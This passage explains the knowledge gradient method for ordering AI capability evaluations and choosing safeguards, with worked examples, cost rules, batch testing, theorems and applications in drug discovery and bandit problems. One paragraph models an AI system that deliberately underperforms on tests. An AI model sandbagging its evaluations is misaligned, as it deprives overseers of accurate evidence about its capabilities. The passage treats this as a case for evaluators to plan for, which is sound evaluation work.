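If the developer has enough staff for only one safeguard, it can no longer sum the separate gains. The method Frazier, Powell and Dayanik published in 2009 computes the knowledge gradient exactly for such choices.

It relies on the fact that one test produces one number. As Z changes, all the estimates move together, and the expected payoff of each action follows a straight line,

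a_k + b_k Z

where a_k is the current expected payoff of action k and b_k is how far it moves when the result is one standard deviation above its forecast. After the test, the evaluator will choose whichever line is highest at the observed Z. The knowledge gradient is therefore

h(a, b) = E[max_k (a_k + b_k Z)] − max_k a_k

The highest line changes only at a few values of Z, so we can calculate the expectation exactly in four steps.

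1. Sort the lines by slope, from lowest to highest. If two lines have the same slope, keep only the one with the higher a.
2. Discard every dominated line, meaning a line that is never the unique highest one at any value of Z.
3. Renumber the remaining lines and find where each crosses the next, c_i = (a_i − a_{i+1})/(b_{i+1} − b_i).
4. Add up (b_{i+1} − b_i) f(−|c_i|) over all the crossings.

In practice, a single scan carries out the second and third steps together. *Online Supplement to "The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs"*, by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, describes the scan. It takes the lines in order of slope and computes where each new line crosses the last line on the list. If they cross at or to the left of the point where the last line became the highest, the last line is dominated, so the scan removes it and compares the new line with the previous one on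 the list. When no more removals are needed, the scan adds the new line to the list.

Suppose the developer can impose one safeguard or none. Before any test, the four actions have expected payoffs of 0 for no safeguard, 0 for cyber, −0.4 for autonomy and 0 for AI research. The cyber test gives them slopes of 0, 0.894, 0.716 and 0.572. In order of slope, the lines are:

| Action | a | b |
|---|---|---|
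| No safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| AI research | 0 | 0.572 |
| Autonomy | −0.4 | 0.716 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0.894 |

The AI research line crosses the first line at 0. The autonomy line crosses the AI research line at 0.4/(0.716 − 0.572) = 2.80, so both stay on the list for now. The cyber line crosses the autonomy line at −0.4/(0.894 − 0.716) = −2.24, which is to the left of 2.80, so the scan removes autonomy. The cyber line then crosses the AI research line at 0, which is where the AI research line became the highest, so the scan removes AI research too. The first line and the cyber line are left, and they cross at 0, so the knowledge gradient is 0.894 × f(0) = 0.357.

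With the autonomy test, the cyber and AI research safeguards have the same line, with a = 0 and b = 0.716, so the first step removes one of them. The autonomy line has a = −0.4 and b = 0.894. It crosses the remaining line at 0.4/(0.894 − 0.716) = 2.24, while the first crossing is at 0. The knowledge gradient is

0.716 f(0) + 0.179 f(−2.24) = 0.2855 + 0.0008 = 0.286

The order has reversed, and the cyber test or the AI research test should now go first, because the developer can act on only one piece of good news and so can't use most of the autonomy test's spillover.

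### Why the sum gives the right answer

As Z increases, the highest line gets steeper at each crossing. Its height is therefore

a_1 + b_1 Z + Σ_i (b_{i+1} − b_i) max(Z − c_i, 0)

The average of max(Z − c, 0) is φ(c) − cΦ(−c), which is f(−c), and the average of b_1 Z is zero. The expected height is therefore a_1 + Σ_i (b_{i+1} − b_i) f(−c_i). We then subtract the best current payoff, max_k a_k, which is the height at Z = 0 and so equals a_1 + Σ_i (b_{i+1} − b_i) max(−c_i, 0).

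If c_i is positive, the second sum has no term for it, and the crossing contributes f(−c_i). If c_i is negative, the crossing contributes f(|c_i|) − |c_i|, which equals f(−|c_i|) because f(z) − f(−z) = z. Both cases give the formula in step 4.

Each term corresponds to one possible change of decision. The factor f(−|c_i|) depends on how surprising a result must be to make the evaluator switch, and b_{i+1} − b_i is how fast the advantage of switching grows as the result moves past that point. In the example, a possible switch to the autonomy safeguard adds only 0.0008, because it requires a result more than two standard deviations above the forecast.

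The method also gives the earlier answer for separate safeguards. Three safeguards have eight combinations, and the payoff of each combination is a straight line in Z because it is the sum of its safeguards' payoffs. For the autonomy test, three of the eight lines remain after the scan: no safeguards, cyber and AI research together, and all three. The crossings are at Z = 0 and Z = 0.447, which correspond to the autonomy results of −0.4 and 0.1 in the plan above. The sum is 1.431 × 0.399 + 0.894 × 0.2146 = 0.763, as before.

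### The cost of the exact calculation

For one test with M lines, sorting takes O(M log M) steps, meaning the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to M log M. The scan takes O(M) steps. Frazier and colleagues show this by counting removals. Each line joins the list once and leaves it at most once, so the scan executes no instruction more than 2(M − 1) times. If there are M alternatives and one test for each, the evaluator repeats the calculation M times, which takes O(M² log M) steps in total. For 20 alternatives this is a few thousand steps, which is negligible compared with running an evaluation. Powell's website links to Frazier's open-source library of knowledge gradient code.

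The number of actions is more likely to cause a problem than the number of tests. Twenty separate safeguards have more than a million combinations. The formula with one term per question avoids listing them and needs only 20 terms for each test. That formula no longer applies if staff can maintain at most five of the 20 safeguards, but then only 21,700 combinations are permitted, and a computer can easily sort that many lines.

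A simple upper limit can save work. From a step in their proof about how far the method can fall short of the best possible one, we get that a single test cannot be worth more than

(highest slope − lowest slope)/√(2π)

for choosing the best alternative. If this limit is below the knowledge gradient of another test, the evaluator can skip the exact calculation. The value is exactly zero if a test moves every alternative by the same amount, because no result can then change their order. Frazier and colleagues also show that when every test has zero value, the evaluator already knows the best alternative, and the only remaining uncertainty is a shift common to all of them.

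### Other actions with linear payoffs

The same calculation applies to any list of actions whose payoffs are linear in the capabilities. If action k has a payoff of p_k + Σ_i w_ki θ_i, its line has

a_k = p_k + Σ_i w_ki μ_i and b_k = Σ_i w_ki σ̃_i(x)

The fixed part, p_k, can represent losses from delay or the staff time an option requires. It shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, because testing the model doesn't change a value that is already known. If harm grows in proportion to capability under each option, a developer who can release a model fully, restrict it to vetted customers or withhold it has three lines, one for each option.

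The next table gives the knowledge gradients for four sets of actions, all with the beliefs and tests from the start of the example. In the last row, the developer either holds the model back, for a payoff of θ_A + θ_B + θ_C, or releases it, for a payoff of 0.

| Available actions | Cyber test | Autonomy test | AI research test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of safeguards | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.714 |
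| At most one safeguard | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| Exactly one safeguard | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| Hold the model back or release it | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.685 |

The autonomy test is best in the first and last rows. It has almost no value when the developer must pick exactly one safeguard, because the choice is then mainly between the cyber and AI research safeguards, and an autonomy result moves both estimates by the same amount. An evaluator who computed these values for the wrong set of actions could easily run the least useful test first.

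With the feature-based prior, in which the values are Xα, the evaluator can update the coefficients α directly. Suppose they have mean m and covariance C, and x is the list of features of the tested alternative. Li and colleagues give the new mean as

m_new = m + Cx (y − x'm)/(λ_x + x'Cx)

and C changes in the same way as Σ did before. The slopes for all the alternatives are XCx/√(λ_x + x'Cx), which the evaluator can put straight into h(a, b). With 10,000 tasks and five features, the evaluator stores 15 variances and covariances instead of about 50 million.

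### When straight lines are not enough

If a payoff is not linear, its expected value after the test follows a curve in Z instead of a line. Suppose the harm from a capability grows as e^θ. With normal beliefs, the expected harm after test x is

exp(μ_i + Σ_new,ii/2 + σ̃_i(x)Z)

The new variance is known in advance, so Z is still the only unknown. The evaluator can compute the best action at a few hundred evenly spaced values of Z and average the payoffs, weighting each by the normal density. This is numerical integration in one dimension, which is fast and has no random error. Simulation is more useful when there are several results at once, or when the beliefs are not normal.

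Frazier's tutorial describes how to estimate the knowledge gradient by simulation. Each repetition draws a random result from its forecast distribution, computes the posterior means that would follow, and subtracts the value of the best decision under current beliefs from the value of the best decision under those means. The estimate is the average of these differences over many repetitions. The tutorial suggests 1,000 repetitions as part of a longer search procedure.

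Whether 1,000 draws are enough depends on whether the evaluator uses the same draws for every test. In the three-question example, the autonomy test leads the cyber test by 0.049. With 1,000 separate draws for each test, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.052, and the simulation puts the cyber test ahead about 18% of the time. If the evaluator uses the same 1,000 values of Z for both tests, most of the random error cancels and the standard error falls to 0.003.

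Modern software uses a similar method. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes an approximation that fixes a set of standard normal values, spread more evenly than ordinary random draws, and uses them to simulate results for each candidate measurement. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions for Image-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) uses 512 such values in BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimisation.

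These papers cover a harder problem than choosing from the evaluator's short list of safeguards. The settings vary continuously, so there are infinitely many lines and no list to sort. One can replace the range with a grid and use the exact algorithm, which Frazier's tutorial describes as working well for a few settings but becoming burdensome for many. The "one-shot" approximation in the 2026 papers instead treats the next measurement and the best decision after each simulated result as unknowns in one large optimisation. With three settings and 512 simulated results, the computer has to choose 1,539 numbers at once. An AI evaluator would need this only for decisions such as setting several continuous parameters of a monitoring system.

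Simulation is also the usual approach when the evaluator uses more than one joint prior. For example, one normal prior might describe a model that tries its best on tests and another a model that deliberately underperforms, with a probability for each. Each new score then changes both the estimates within each prior and the probabilities of the two priors, so the overall estimates are no longer linear in the score. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) computes the knowledge gradient for such mixtures by drawing simulated results from the mixture. Its mixture also assigns each observation to one of several regimes, and an exact calculation would have to redo all the assignments after every simulated result.

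### Comparisons between two questions

A result that isn't normal does not always require simulation. As with a single pass-or-fail task, a comparison has only two possible outcomes, so the evaluator can average over both. Suppose experts watch the model work and judge whether it is further above its cyber threshold or its AI research threshold. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* gives an exact formula for such comparisons. If the judgment is that θ_i is larger than θ_j, the new mean of any question k is

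μ_k + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] × Cov(θ_k, θ_i − θ_j)/√(Var(θ_i − θ_j) + 1)

where τ = (μ_i − μ_j)/√(Var(θ_i − θ_j) + 1). The 1 is the variance of the experts' error in judging the difference.

With the prior from the start of the example, the difference between cyber and AI research has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.64 = 0.72. Its covariance with the cyber level is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the experts choose cyber, the cyber estimate rises by

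0.798 × 0.36/√1.72 = 0.219

and the AI research estimate falls by the same amount. The autonomy estimate stays where it was, because autonomy is equally correlated with both. If the experts choose AI research, the two changes are reversed.

For a developer who must pick exactly one safeguard, this comparison is worth 0.219 and the cyber test is worth 0.128, even though the experts' judgments are much noisier than the test. The comparison is worth more because it measures the gap between the two leading candidates, and only that gap matters for this choice. For a developer who decides on each safeguard separately, the comparison is still worth 0.219, but the autonomy test is worth 0.763.

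The formula is exact only for the next comparison. After that, the posterior is no longer normal, so the evaluator has to approximate it with a normal distribution before calculating the value of another comparison.

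## Account for cost, batches and later rounds

The calculations so far assume that every test requires the same resources and that no other test will follow. In practice, one evaluation may take an afternoon and another several weeks of expert time, and the evaluator can often run more than one.

### Dividing by cost

The simplest way to account for cost is to divide each test's knowledge gradient by its cost, c_x, and run the test with the highest ratio. In the example with three separate safeguards, the autonomy test had a knowledge gradient of 0.763 and the cyber and AI research tests had 0.714 each. If the autonomy test costs 2 and the others cost 1, its ratio falls to about 0.381 and one of the others should go first. The autonomy test no longer ranks first once it costs about 7% more than the others.

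The ratio is a good guide when the evaluator can spend the savings on another test. With a budget of 2, the evaluator can run either the autonomy test alone, which is worth 0.763, or both of the others, which are worth 0.888 together, as shown below. But if there is only time for one test before the decision, the savings can't buy more information, so the evaluator should run the autonomy test if the budget covers it.

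*Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compares the ratio to a well-known approach to the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. The approach takes items in order of value per unit of cost, and the paper cites a guarantee that this achieves at least half the best possible total. The standard proof also needs a final comparison with the most valuable single item. The guarantee assumes that the items' values add up, as they do for tests of uncorrelated questions with separate safeguards.

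The values of separate tests can't simply be added when the developer picks a single best alternative. Astudillo and colleagues prove that choosing tests by expected improvement per unit of cost can then do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. The knowledge gradient per unit of cost has the same weakness. Suppose a developer must choose one of 101 safeguards, all with an estimated net benefit of 0 and independent beliefs. The benefit of one safeguard has a standard deviation of 10, and an exact test of it costs 100. The benefits of the others have standard deviations of 0.2, and exact tests cost 1 each. The budget is 100.

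A cheap test has a ratio of 0.080, against 0.040 for the expensive one, so the evaluator runs a cheap test. The remaining budget of 99 is too small for the expensive test, which leaves only cheap ones. After a hundred cheap tests, the best safeguard has an average benefit of about 0.50, whereas the expensive test alone would have been worth 3.99. The evaluator could have avoided this mistake by comparing the plan with the most valuable single test the budget allows.

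Ignoring cost can also be arbitrarily bad. If an expensive test is only slightly more valuable than each of many cheap ones, an evaluator who ignores cost spends the whole budget on it. One compromise is to divide by c_x^ν, where ν is the share of the budget that remains. This penalizes expensive tests less as the budget runs down. In the three-question example, the autonomy test would rank first only when less than about 10% of the budget was left, so the compromise hardly differs from the plain ratio for most of the budget.

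The cost may be uncertain. If the autonomy test will cost either 1 or 3 with equal probability, dividing by the expected cost gives 0.381, but averaging the two ratios gives 0.509. Astudillo and colleagues average the ratios when they test this rule. Their own method puts a prior on the costs and plans several steps ahead within the budget, so it can also account for what an early test reveals about the cost of later ones.

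### Subtracting the cost

If the evaluator can express costs in the same units as the payoffs, they can instead run the test with the highest KG(x) − c_x and stop when no test has a positive difference. The next table varies the overall cost of testing but keeps the autonomy test at twice the cost of the cyber test.

| Cost of cyber test | Cost of autonomy test | Cyber KG minus cost | Autonomy KG minus cost |
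|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.704 | 0.743 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.614 | 0.563 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.086 | −0.837 |

The ratio favours the cyber test in every row. Subtraction favours the autonomy test when testing is cheap and the cyber test when it is more expensive, and rejects both in the last row. In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) criticise expected improvement per unit of cost for the same reason. When all points cost the same, it selects the same points whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000. They acknowledge that it works well on many practical problems.

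The ratio works well when a fixed budget has no other use, because nobody has to decide how much prevented harm an hour of staff time is worth. Subtraction makes more sense when each test delays a release or takes staff from other safety work. But multiplying all the payoffs by the same number can then change the ranking of the tests, so people who agree on the relative harms may still disagree about which test to run.

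Xie and colleagues take a different approach, based on the Pandora's box problem from economics. Each box contains an unknown reward, and opening it has a known cost. The person can stop at any time and take the best reward found so far. Every box has an index g, the reward already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For a normal reward with mean μ and standard deviation s, g solves

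s f((μ − g)/s) = c

The best policy is to open the box with the highest index and stop when the best reward found is at least as high as every remaining index. Suppose a filter and a monitoring system both have an estimated benefit of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Exact tests cost 0.1 for the filter and 0.4 for the monitoring system. The ratio is twice as high for the filter, but the indices are 0.90 for the filter and 0.99 for the monitoring system, so the monitoring system should be tested first. If both costs double, the indices fall to 0.49 and about 0, and the filter should be tested first.

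The policy is optimal only if the rewards are independent. Xie and colleagues adapt it to correlated beliefs by recomputing the indices from the posterior after each result. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The original problem also requires people to open a box before taking its reward, but a developer can adopt a safeguard without testing it.

### When one test says too little

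An evaluator who subtracts the cost from a one-test knowledge gradient can stop too early. Suppose a capability's estimate is one unit below its threshold, with a variance of 1, and each test has an independent noise variance of 4. A single test is worth 0.0020 because its result would rarely change the decision. But n repeats are equivalent to one test with a noise variance of 4/n, so the evaluator can value them together with the usual formula.

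| Number of repeats | Value | Value per repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |
| 4 | 0.0251 | 0.0063 |
| 8 | 0.0435 | 0.0054 |

If each test costs 0.005, an evaluator who calculates the value of only one test would stop, even though four tests would cost 0.020 and be worth 0.025. The simplest fix is to compute the value for several numbers of repeats and use the best value per repeat when comparing this test with others. The evaluator must first separate out any shared error, because repeats don't reduce it.

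The same effect can make it better to concentrate tests on one capability than to spread them evenly. If two such capabilities are uncorrelated and have separate safeguards, four tests of one are worth 0.025, while two tests of each are worth 0.020 in total. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds that when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them.

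If the first two of four planned repeats give results far below the threshold, the other two may not be worth running. In *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach to Simulation Selection*, Chick and Frazier (2009) therefore calculate the value of continuing to test when the evaluator can stop after any result. For a single system compared with a known payoff m, they derive an approximate rule to keep testing while the estimate is within a certain distance of m. That distance shrinks as results accumulate, because later results are less likely to change the decision.

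Chick and Frazier extend their stopping rules to several systems but assume independent beliefs, so their calculation leaves out spillover. *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* also bases its heuristics for several unknown alternatives on the optimal rule for one, and attributes most of the improvement over earlier procedures to valuing the option to stop.

### Two tests at the same time

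If two teams can work in parallel, the evaluator has to choose a pair of tests before seeing either result. To compare pairs, the evaluator needs to know how far the two results together could move each estimate, because adding the two tests' knowledge gradients would count the same information twice.

Let S be the set of tests. Σ_SS contains the covariances among the tested questions, Λ_S is a diagonal matrix of their noise variances, and Σ_iS lists the covariances of question i with the tested questions. The results have the covariance matrix M = Σ_SS + Λ_S, and the standard deviation of the new estimate for question i is

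s_i = √(Σ_iS M⁻¹ Σ_Si)

For separate safeguards, the value of the batch is then Σ_i s_i f(−|μ_i|/s_i), as for a single test. Only the standard deviations have changed.

For the cyber and AI research tests, M is [1.25 0.64; 0.64 1.25]. Autonomy has a covariance of 0.8 with both, so

s_B² = 2 × 0.8² / (1.25 + 0.64) = 0.677

and s_B is 0.823. The same calculation gives 0.904 for the other two questions. These are the values for four possible batches:

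| Pair of tests | Cyber s_i | Autonomy s_i | AI research s_i | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and AI research | 0.904 | 0.823 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| Autonomy and cyber | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.731 | 0.855 |
| Autonomy twice | 0.754 | 0.943 | 0.754 | 0.811 |
| Cyber twice | 0.943 | 0.754 | 0.603 | 0.759 |

The autonomy test is the best single test because it gives the evaluator a little information about everything, but the best pair is cyber and AI research, which together cover the same areas more precisely. Each directly informs one evenly balanced decision, and together they also provide most of the information that a direct autonomy test would. If the evaluator pairs autonomy with cyber instead, the AI research estimate relies on indirect evidence, and the cyber result adds little to it.

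Choosing tests one at a time would miss the best pair. The evaluator would start with autonomy, add cyber or AI research, and end up with 0.855. Wu and Frazier (2016), in *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization*, avoid this by valuing all the points in a batch together. With q tests there are q independent standard normal variables, and the new means are

μ_new = μ + Σ_S (D')⁻¹ Z_q

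where Σ_S contains the columns of Σ for the tested questions, Z_q is the vector of normal variables, and D is the Cholesky factor of M, a triangular matrix with DD' = M.

Separate safeguards need no simulation, because each decision depends on only one of the new means. If the developer has staff for only one safeguard, the payoffs no longer lie on lines in a single variable, so the exact method of sorting lines doesn't work. Wu and Frazier estimate the value of each batch by simulation, using random draws of Z_q. This gives the best batch if no more tests will follow, but it doesn't account for later batches.

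### Adapting the second test to the first result

If the evaluator can wait for the first result before choosing the second test, perhaps starting with autonomy is better after all. The value of a two-test plan that starts with x is

KG(x) + E[max_x' KG(x' after the result of x)]

We can compute this by numerical integration over the first result, finding the best second test at each value of Z.

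In the example, waiting for the first result before choosing the second test doesn't make up for starting with autonomy. After an autonomy test, the cyber and AI research tests tie for best at every value of Z, and either adds 0.092 on average, for a total of 0.855. After a cyber test, the AI research test is best at every value of Z and adds 0.174 on average, for a total of 0.888. The first result never changes which test should come next, so the adaptive plans are worth exactly as much as the batches. An evaluator who starts with autonomy loses about 0.033, or 4% of the value of the best plan.

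The loss could disappear with a third round. All three tests together are worth 0.934, and their order doesn't matter.

Waiting for the first result is still useful if testing has a cost. An AI research test is worth 0.367 after a cyber result that matches its forecast, but 0.016 after a cyber result two standard deviations above the forecast. If the second test costs 0.05, the evaluator should skip it in about one case in six. With a batch, the evaluator has already paid for both tests before seeing the cyber result. The evaluator has to weigh this saving against the extra time that sequential testing takes.

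### What the theorems promise

The 2009 paper by Frazier and colleagues proves three results about the knowledge gradient for choosing the best alternative. The first is that it is optimal when one test remains, provided that all tests cost the same and the prior and noise model are correct. This follows from its definition. With two tests remaining, it can fall short of optimal, as in the example above.

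The paper also proves that as the number of tests grows without limit, the evaluator learns which alternative is best. The value of measuring an alternative again falls toward zero as its measurements accumulate. If a test of some other alternative were still valuable in the limit, its knowledge gradient would eventually be the highest, and the evaluator would have to return to it. So in the limit no test has any value, which can happen only if the evaluator knows the best alternative.

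Frazier and colleagues warn that convergence is weak evidence of good performance with a limited number of tests. Measuring every alternative equally often also converges, but it often performs poorly. A policy could use the knowledge gradient once and equal allocation afterwards, and it would be optimal with one test and converge in the limit, so even both properties together don't guarantee good performance. Apart from how ties are broken, the knowledge gradient is the only policy that has both properties and uses the same rule at every step.

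Convergence also doesn't mean that the evaluator will test every question. If the prior treats two capabilities as perfectly correlated, the evaluator can keep testing one and infer the other, so it may never find out if that assumption is wrong. The theorem also requires that the evaluator can measure each alternative directly with independent errors, so it doesn't cover a risk that the evaluator can observe only through a proxy.

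The third result limits the loss for any number of tests, N. The expected loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

(1/√(2π)) × (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_{N−1})

where D_k is the largest difference between two alternatives' updates that any test could cause after k earlier tests, and we choose the earlier tests to make the sum as large as possible. With one test the sum is empty and the loss is zero. Each further test adds a term, so the bound gets looser even if the actual loss stays small.

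The same argument applies to the eight combinations of safeguards in the example. After a cyber test, an AI research test can move the three estimates by 0.133, 0.407 and 0.700. The largest difference is between imposing all three safeguards and imposing none, so D_1 is the sum of these three numbers, 1.240. Dividing by √(2π) gives a maximum loss of 0.495 for two tests, about 15 times the actual loss of 0.033. Perfect knowledge of all three capabilities would be worth only 1.028, so this bound is too loose to be much use to an evaluator.

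Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove a stronger bound under an extra assumption. If the value of information is submodular, meaning that a test never adds more after other tests than it would have before them, the knowledge gradient achieves at least

1 − ((N − 1)/N)^N

of the best possible value. This is 75% for two tests and 67% for five, and it approaches 63% as N grows. The bound applies to a modified measure of value, which averages over the sets of tests a policy might run but ignores how earlier results led to each set.

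The assumption fails in the example with noisy repeats, where the first test is worth 0.0020 and the second adds 0.0078. It is therefore least reliable for noisy tests of capabilities that seem safely below a threshold, and such tests are common in AI risk evaluation. Wang and Powell say there is no simple way to check submodularity for correlated beliefs and suggest numerical approximation. For separate safeguards, the batch formula makes the check fairly easy, since the evaluator can compare what a test adds to different sets. Wang and Powell also note that with two alternatives and independent beliefs, the knowledge gradient is optimal for any number of tests.

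### Planning a few tests ahead

A practical compromise is to compare small sets of tests instead of single tests. The evaluator lists every set of two or three tests that fits the budget, including sets that repeat a test, and computes each set's value with the batch formula. With 20 available tests, there are 1,540 sets of three, and for separate safeguards each set requires only a 3 × 3 matrix and 20 terms. The evaluator runs one test from the best set, updates the beliefs and makes a new list.

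This method leaves out the value of being able to change the plan after the first result. An adaptive evaluator could still follow the original plan, so the value of a fixed set is a lower limit on what the evaluator can achieve. If the sets have different costs, the evaluator can subtract each set's total cost from its value, counting any shared setup only once.

The method also handles fixed budgets better than the ratio does, because it values the tests in combination. Suppose again that the autonomy test costs 2 and the others cost 1. With a budget of 3, running the cyber test twice and the AI research test once is worth 0.911, compared with 0.855 for autonomy and cyber. With a budget of 4, one test of each question is worth 0.934, slightly more than the 0.932 for two cyber tests and two AI research tests. So the autonomy test can be worth twice the price, but only after the evaluator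 has paid for the other two.

A full lookahead would also let every later choice depend on the results so far, but the computation grows quickly. With 20 tests and ten simulated results for each, three steps produce eight million possible histories. Astudillo and colleagues reduce the work by drawing a limited number of simulated results and optimising all the later choices together. An evaluator with a short list of tests can more easily compare fixed sets, and can use a two-step calculation like the one above to check whether adapting to the results would change the first choice.

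## Results in simulation, bandit problems and drug discovery

The theorems on the knowledge gradient cover the last test before a decision and the limit as the number of tests grows without bound. Evidence for the cases in between comes mostly from simulations, where the experimenter knows the right answer and can count how often each method finds it.

Correlated beliefs can help in two ways in these experiments. The evaluator can use the correlations to update estimates for other questions after each result, and to choose the test whose result will change the most estimates. Many comparisons change both uses at once, so they can't show which one produced the gain.

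### Updating with correlations and choosing with them

The example with three questions and separate safeguards shows how different the two gains can be. The estimates for cyber, autonomy and AI research are 0, −0.4 and 0, every test costs the same, and autonomy has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two. We can compare three evaluators. The first ignores the correlations. The second uses each result to update all three estimates but runs the test with the highest direct value, as if the questions were independent. The third uses the full knowledge gradient.

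| Use of the correlations | Value of one test | Value of two tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.714 |
| Updating only | 0.714 | 0.885 |
| Updating and choosing | 0.763 | 0.855 |

With one test, the correlations raise the value from 0.357 to 0.763. Updating beliefs accounts for 88% of the increase, and the other 0.049 comes from choosing the autonomy test instead of the cyber test.

With two tests, the evaluator who uses the correlations only to update beliefs does better than the one who also uses them to choose tests. The second evaluator, who follows the full knowledge gradient, starts with autonomy and therefore misses the best pair, cyber and AI research. The first, who chooses by direct value alone, starts with cyber and goes on to AI research about three times out of four. In the remaining cases, the cyber result moves the autonomy estimate close to its threshold, so the evaluator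 tests autonomy instead.

All three evaluators in the table face the same true correlations, so the loss from using these correlations to choose tests comes entirely from looking only one test ahead. The loss is small here, but it shows that correct information about correlations can make a method's choices worse.

### The 2009 experiments

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik tested the correlated knowledge gradient on ranking and selection problems, where only the final choice counts. A common measure of performance is opportunity cost, the true value of the best alternative minus the true value of the one the method selects. If the best safeguard has a net benefit of 3 and the developer adopts one with a net benefit of 2.4, the opportunity cost is 0.6.

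According to Mes and colleagues, the correlated version did significantly better than methods that ignore the covariance structure, though it needed the covariance matrix in advance. This is expected when many alternatives are related. A method that treats them as unrelated has to measure each one, while a method that uses the similarity between neighbouring points can rule out whole regions after a few measurements. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from better choices of what to measure, because methods that ignore the covariance structure also lose its benefit when updating beliefs.

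### A rough structure can be enough

The hierarchical knowledge gradient, which combines averages at several levels of aggregation, doesn't need a covariance matrix. Experiments with it therefore give some idea of how precisely the evaluator needs to know the correlations. Mes and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated functions over 128 points. It grouped the points in pairs, then in fours, and so on up to the whole range, whatever the shape of the function.

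That was enough to beat the independent knowledge gradient early on. The independent version became useful only after measuring all 128 points once, and then its opportunity cost fell quickly. Its weakness was therefore largely in how it updated its beliefs, because a measurement at one point did not change its estimates for the points it had not yet measured.

Mes and colleagues also tried a minimal version with just one level of averages above the individual points. They give no figures, but say that it still did significantly better than random exploration and the independent version as long as there were no more measurements than alternatives. Their explanation is that the overall average serves as the estimate for every unmeasured point, so if a measured point turns out to be below average, the method tends not to return to it while unmeasured points remain.

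For an AI evaluator, the equivalent would be a prior with only a shared general level. These results suggest that even this simple prior could provide much of the gain, at least when the aim is to find the best of many alternatives. It would help less with questions whose answers have little to do with general capability, such as a model's propensity to cause harm unprompted.

The structure was harder to exploit in the transport experiment, in which a trucking company had to decide where to send a driver, given the driver's home region and type of fleet. The 25 locations, 25 home regions and six fleet types give 3,750 combinations, but Mes and colleagues excluded those in which Canadian or western drivers would work outside their area. The values of the remaining 2,725 were based on the six-hump camelback function, a standard test surface with several peaks and valleys, with added jumps between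 fleet types. The hierarchical method needed fewer than 1,200 measurements, less than half the 2,725 that the independent version would have needed to try each combination once.

### Drug discovery

Chemists developing a drug often start with a molecule that has some effect and test variants of it. There may be tens of thousands of variants, each test is slow and expensive, and variants with similar structures tend to behave similarly. In *The Knowledge‐Gradient Algorithm for Sequencing Experiments in Drug Discovery* (2011), Negoescu, Frazier and Powell treat this as a ranking and selection problem in which each molecule is an alternative and the aim is to maximise the expected quality of the best compound discovered.

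"The Knowledge-Gradient Algorithm for Sequencing Experiments in Drug Discovery" reports that using correlations between molecules dramatically reduces the number of tests required. The 2009 algorithm needed so much computation that it could handle only a few thousand alternatives. The paper makes the algorithm more efficient and demonstrates it on a problem with 87,120 alternatives.

A covariance matrix for 87,120 molecules has about 3.8 billion different entries. The number of steps in the original calculation grows roughly with M² log M, so choosing one test would take about 1,200 times as many steps with 87,120 molecules as with 3,000.

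The feature-based prior described earlier avoids most of this work. Variants of the same molecule differ in which chemical groups are attached at particular sites. If the effects of these groups add up, a chemist can keep beliefs about the groups and use those beliefs to derive the correlations between molecules. With 50 groups, that means 1,275 variances and covariances. Testing one molecule then changes the estimates for all the others that share a group with it.

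### Bandit problems, where every test has a payoff

In a multi-armed bandit problem, each measurement also brings a reward. For example, a website that tests two advertisements earns money from both during the test. The aim is to maximise the total reward over time, not just the quality of a final choice. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted the knowledge gradient to such problems in *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems* (2012). With rewards that continue indefinitely, the rule selects the alternative, or arm, with the highest value of

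μ_x + [γ/(1 − γ)] × KG(x)

The first term is the expected reward from the next pull. The second is the expected improvement in all later rewards if the player learns from that pull, then stops learning and always picks the arm that looks best. The knowledge gradient has nine times the weight of the immediate reward when γ is 0.9, and 99 times when γ is 0.99.

Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier (2012) present handling correlated beliefs as a major advantage of the method and report that it outperforms many other policies when beliefs are correlated. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) described those results as mixed and questioned the comparison in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*.

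Edwards and colleagues object that the 2012 paper compared the knowledge gradient with an approximation to the Gittins index that can be very poor. The Gittins index is a score for each arm that gives the optimal policy when the arms are independent and the rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon. In one of their experiments with independent arms, the approximation lost more than 38% of the optimal reward when measurements were precise, so beating it is not strong evidence for the knowledge gradient.

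The 2012 experiments also ran for a fixed 50 measurements without discounting. The approximation needs a discount factor, so Ryzhov and colleagues tuned one. A good policy explores less as the end approaches, but one with a constant discount factor does not. Some of the knowledge gradient's advantage could therefore come from accounting for how many measurements remain, rather than from accounting for correlation.

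### The test that separates the two gains

Edwards and colleagues designed an experiment that isolates the effect of choosing. There were ten arms with prior means of 0 and prior variances of 1, and the correlation between arms i and j was

exp(−κ(i − j)²)

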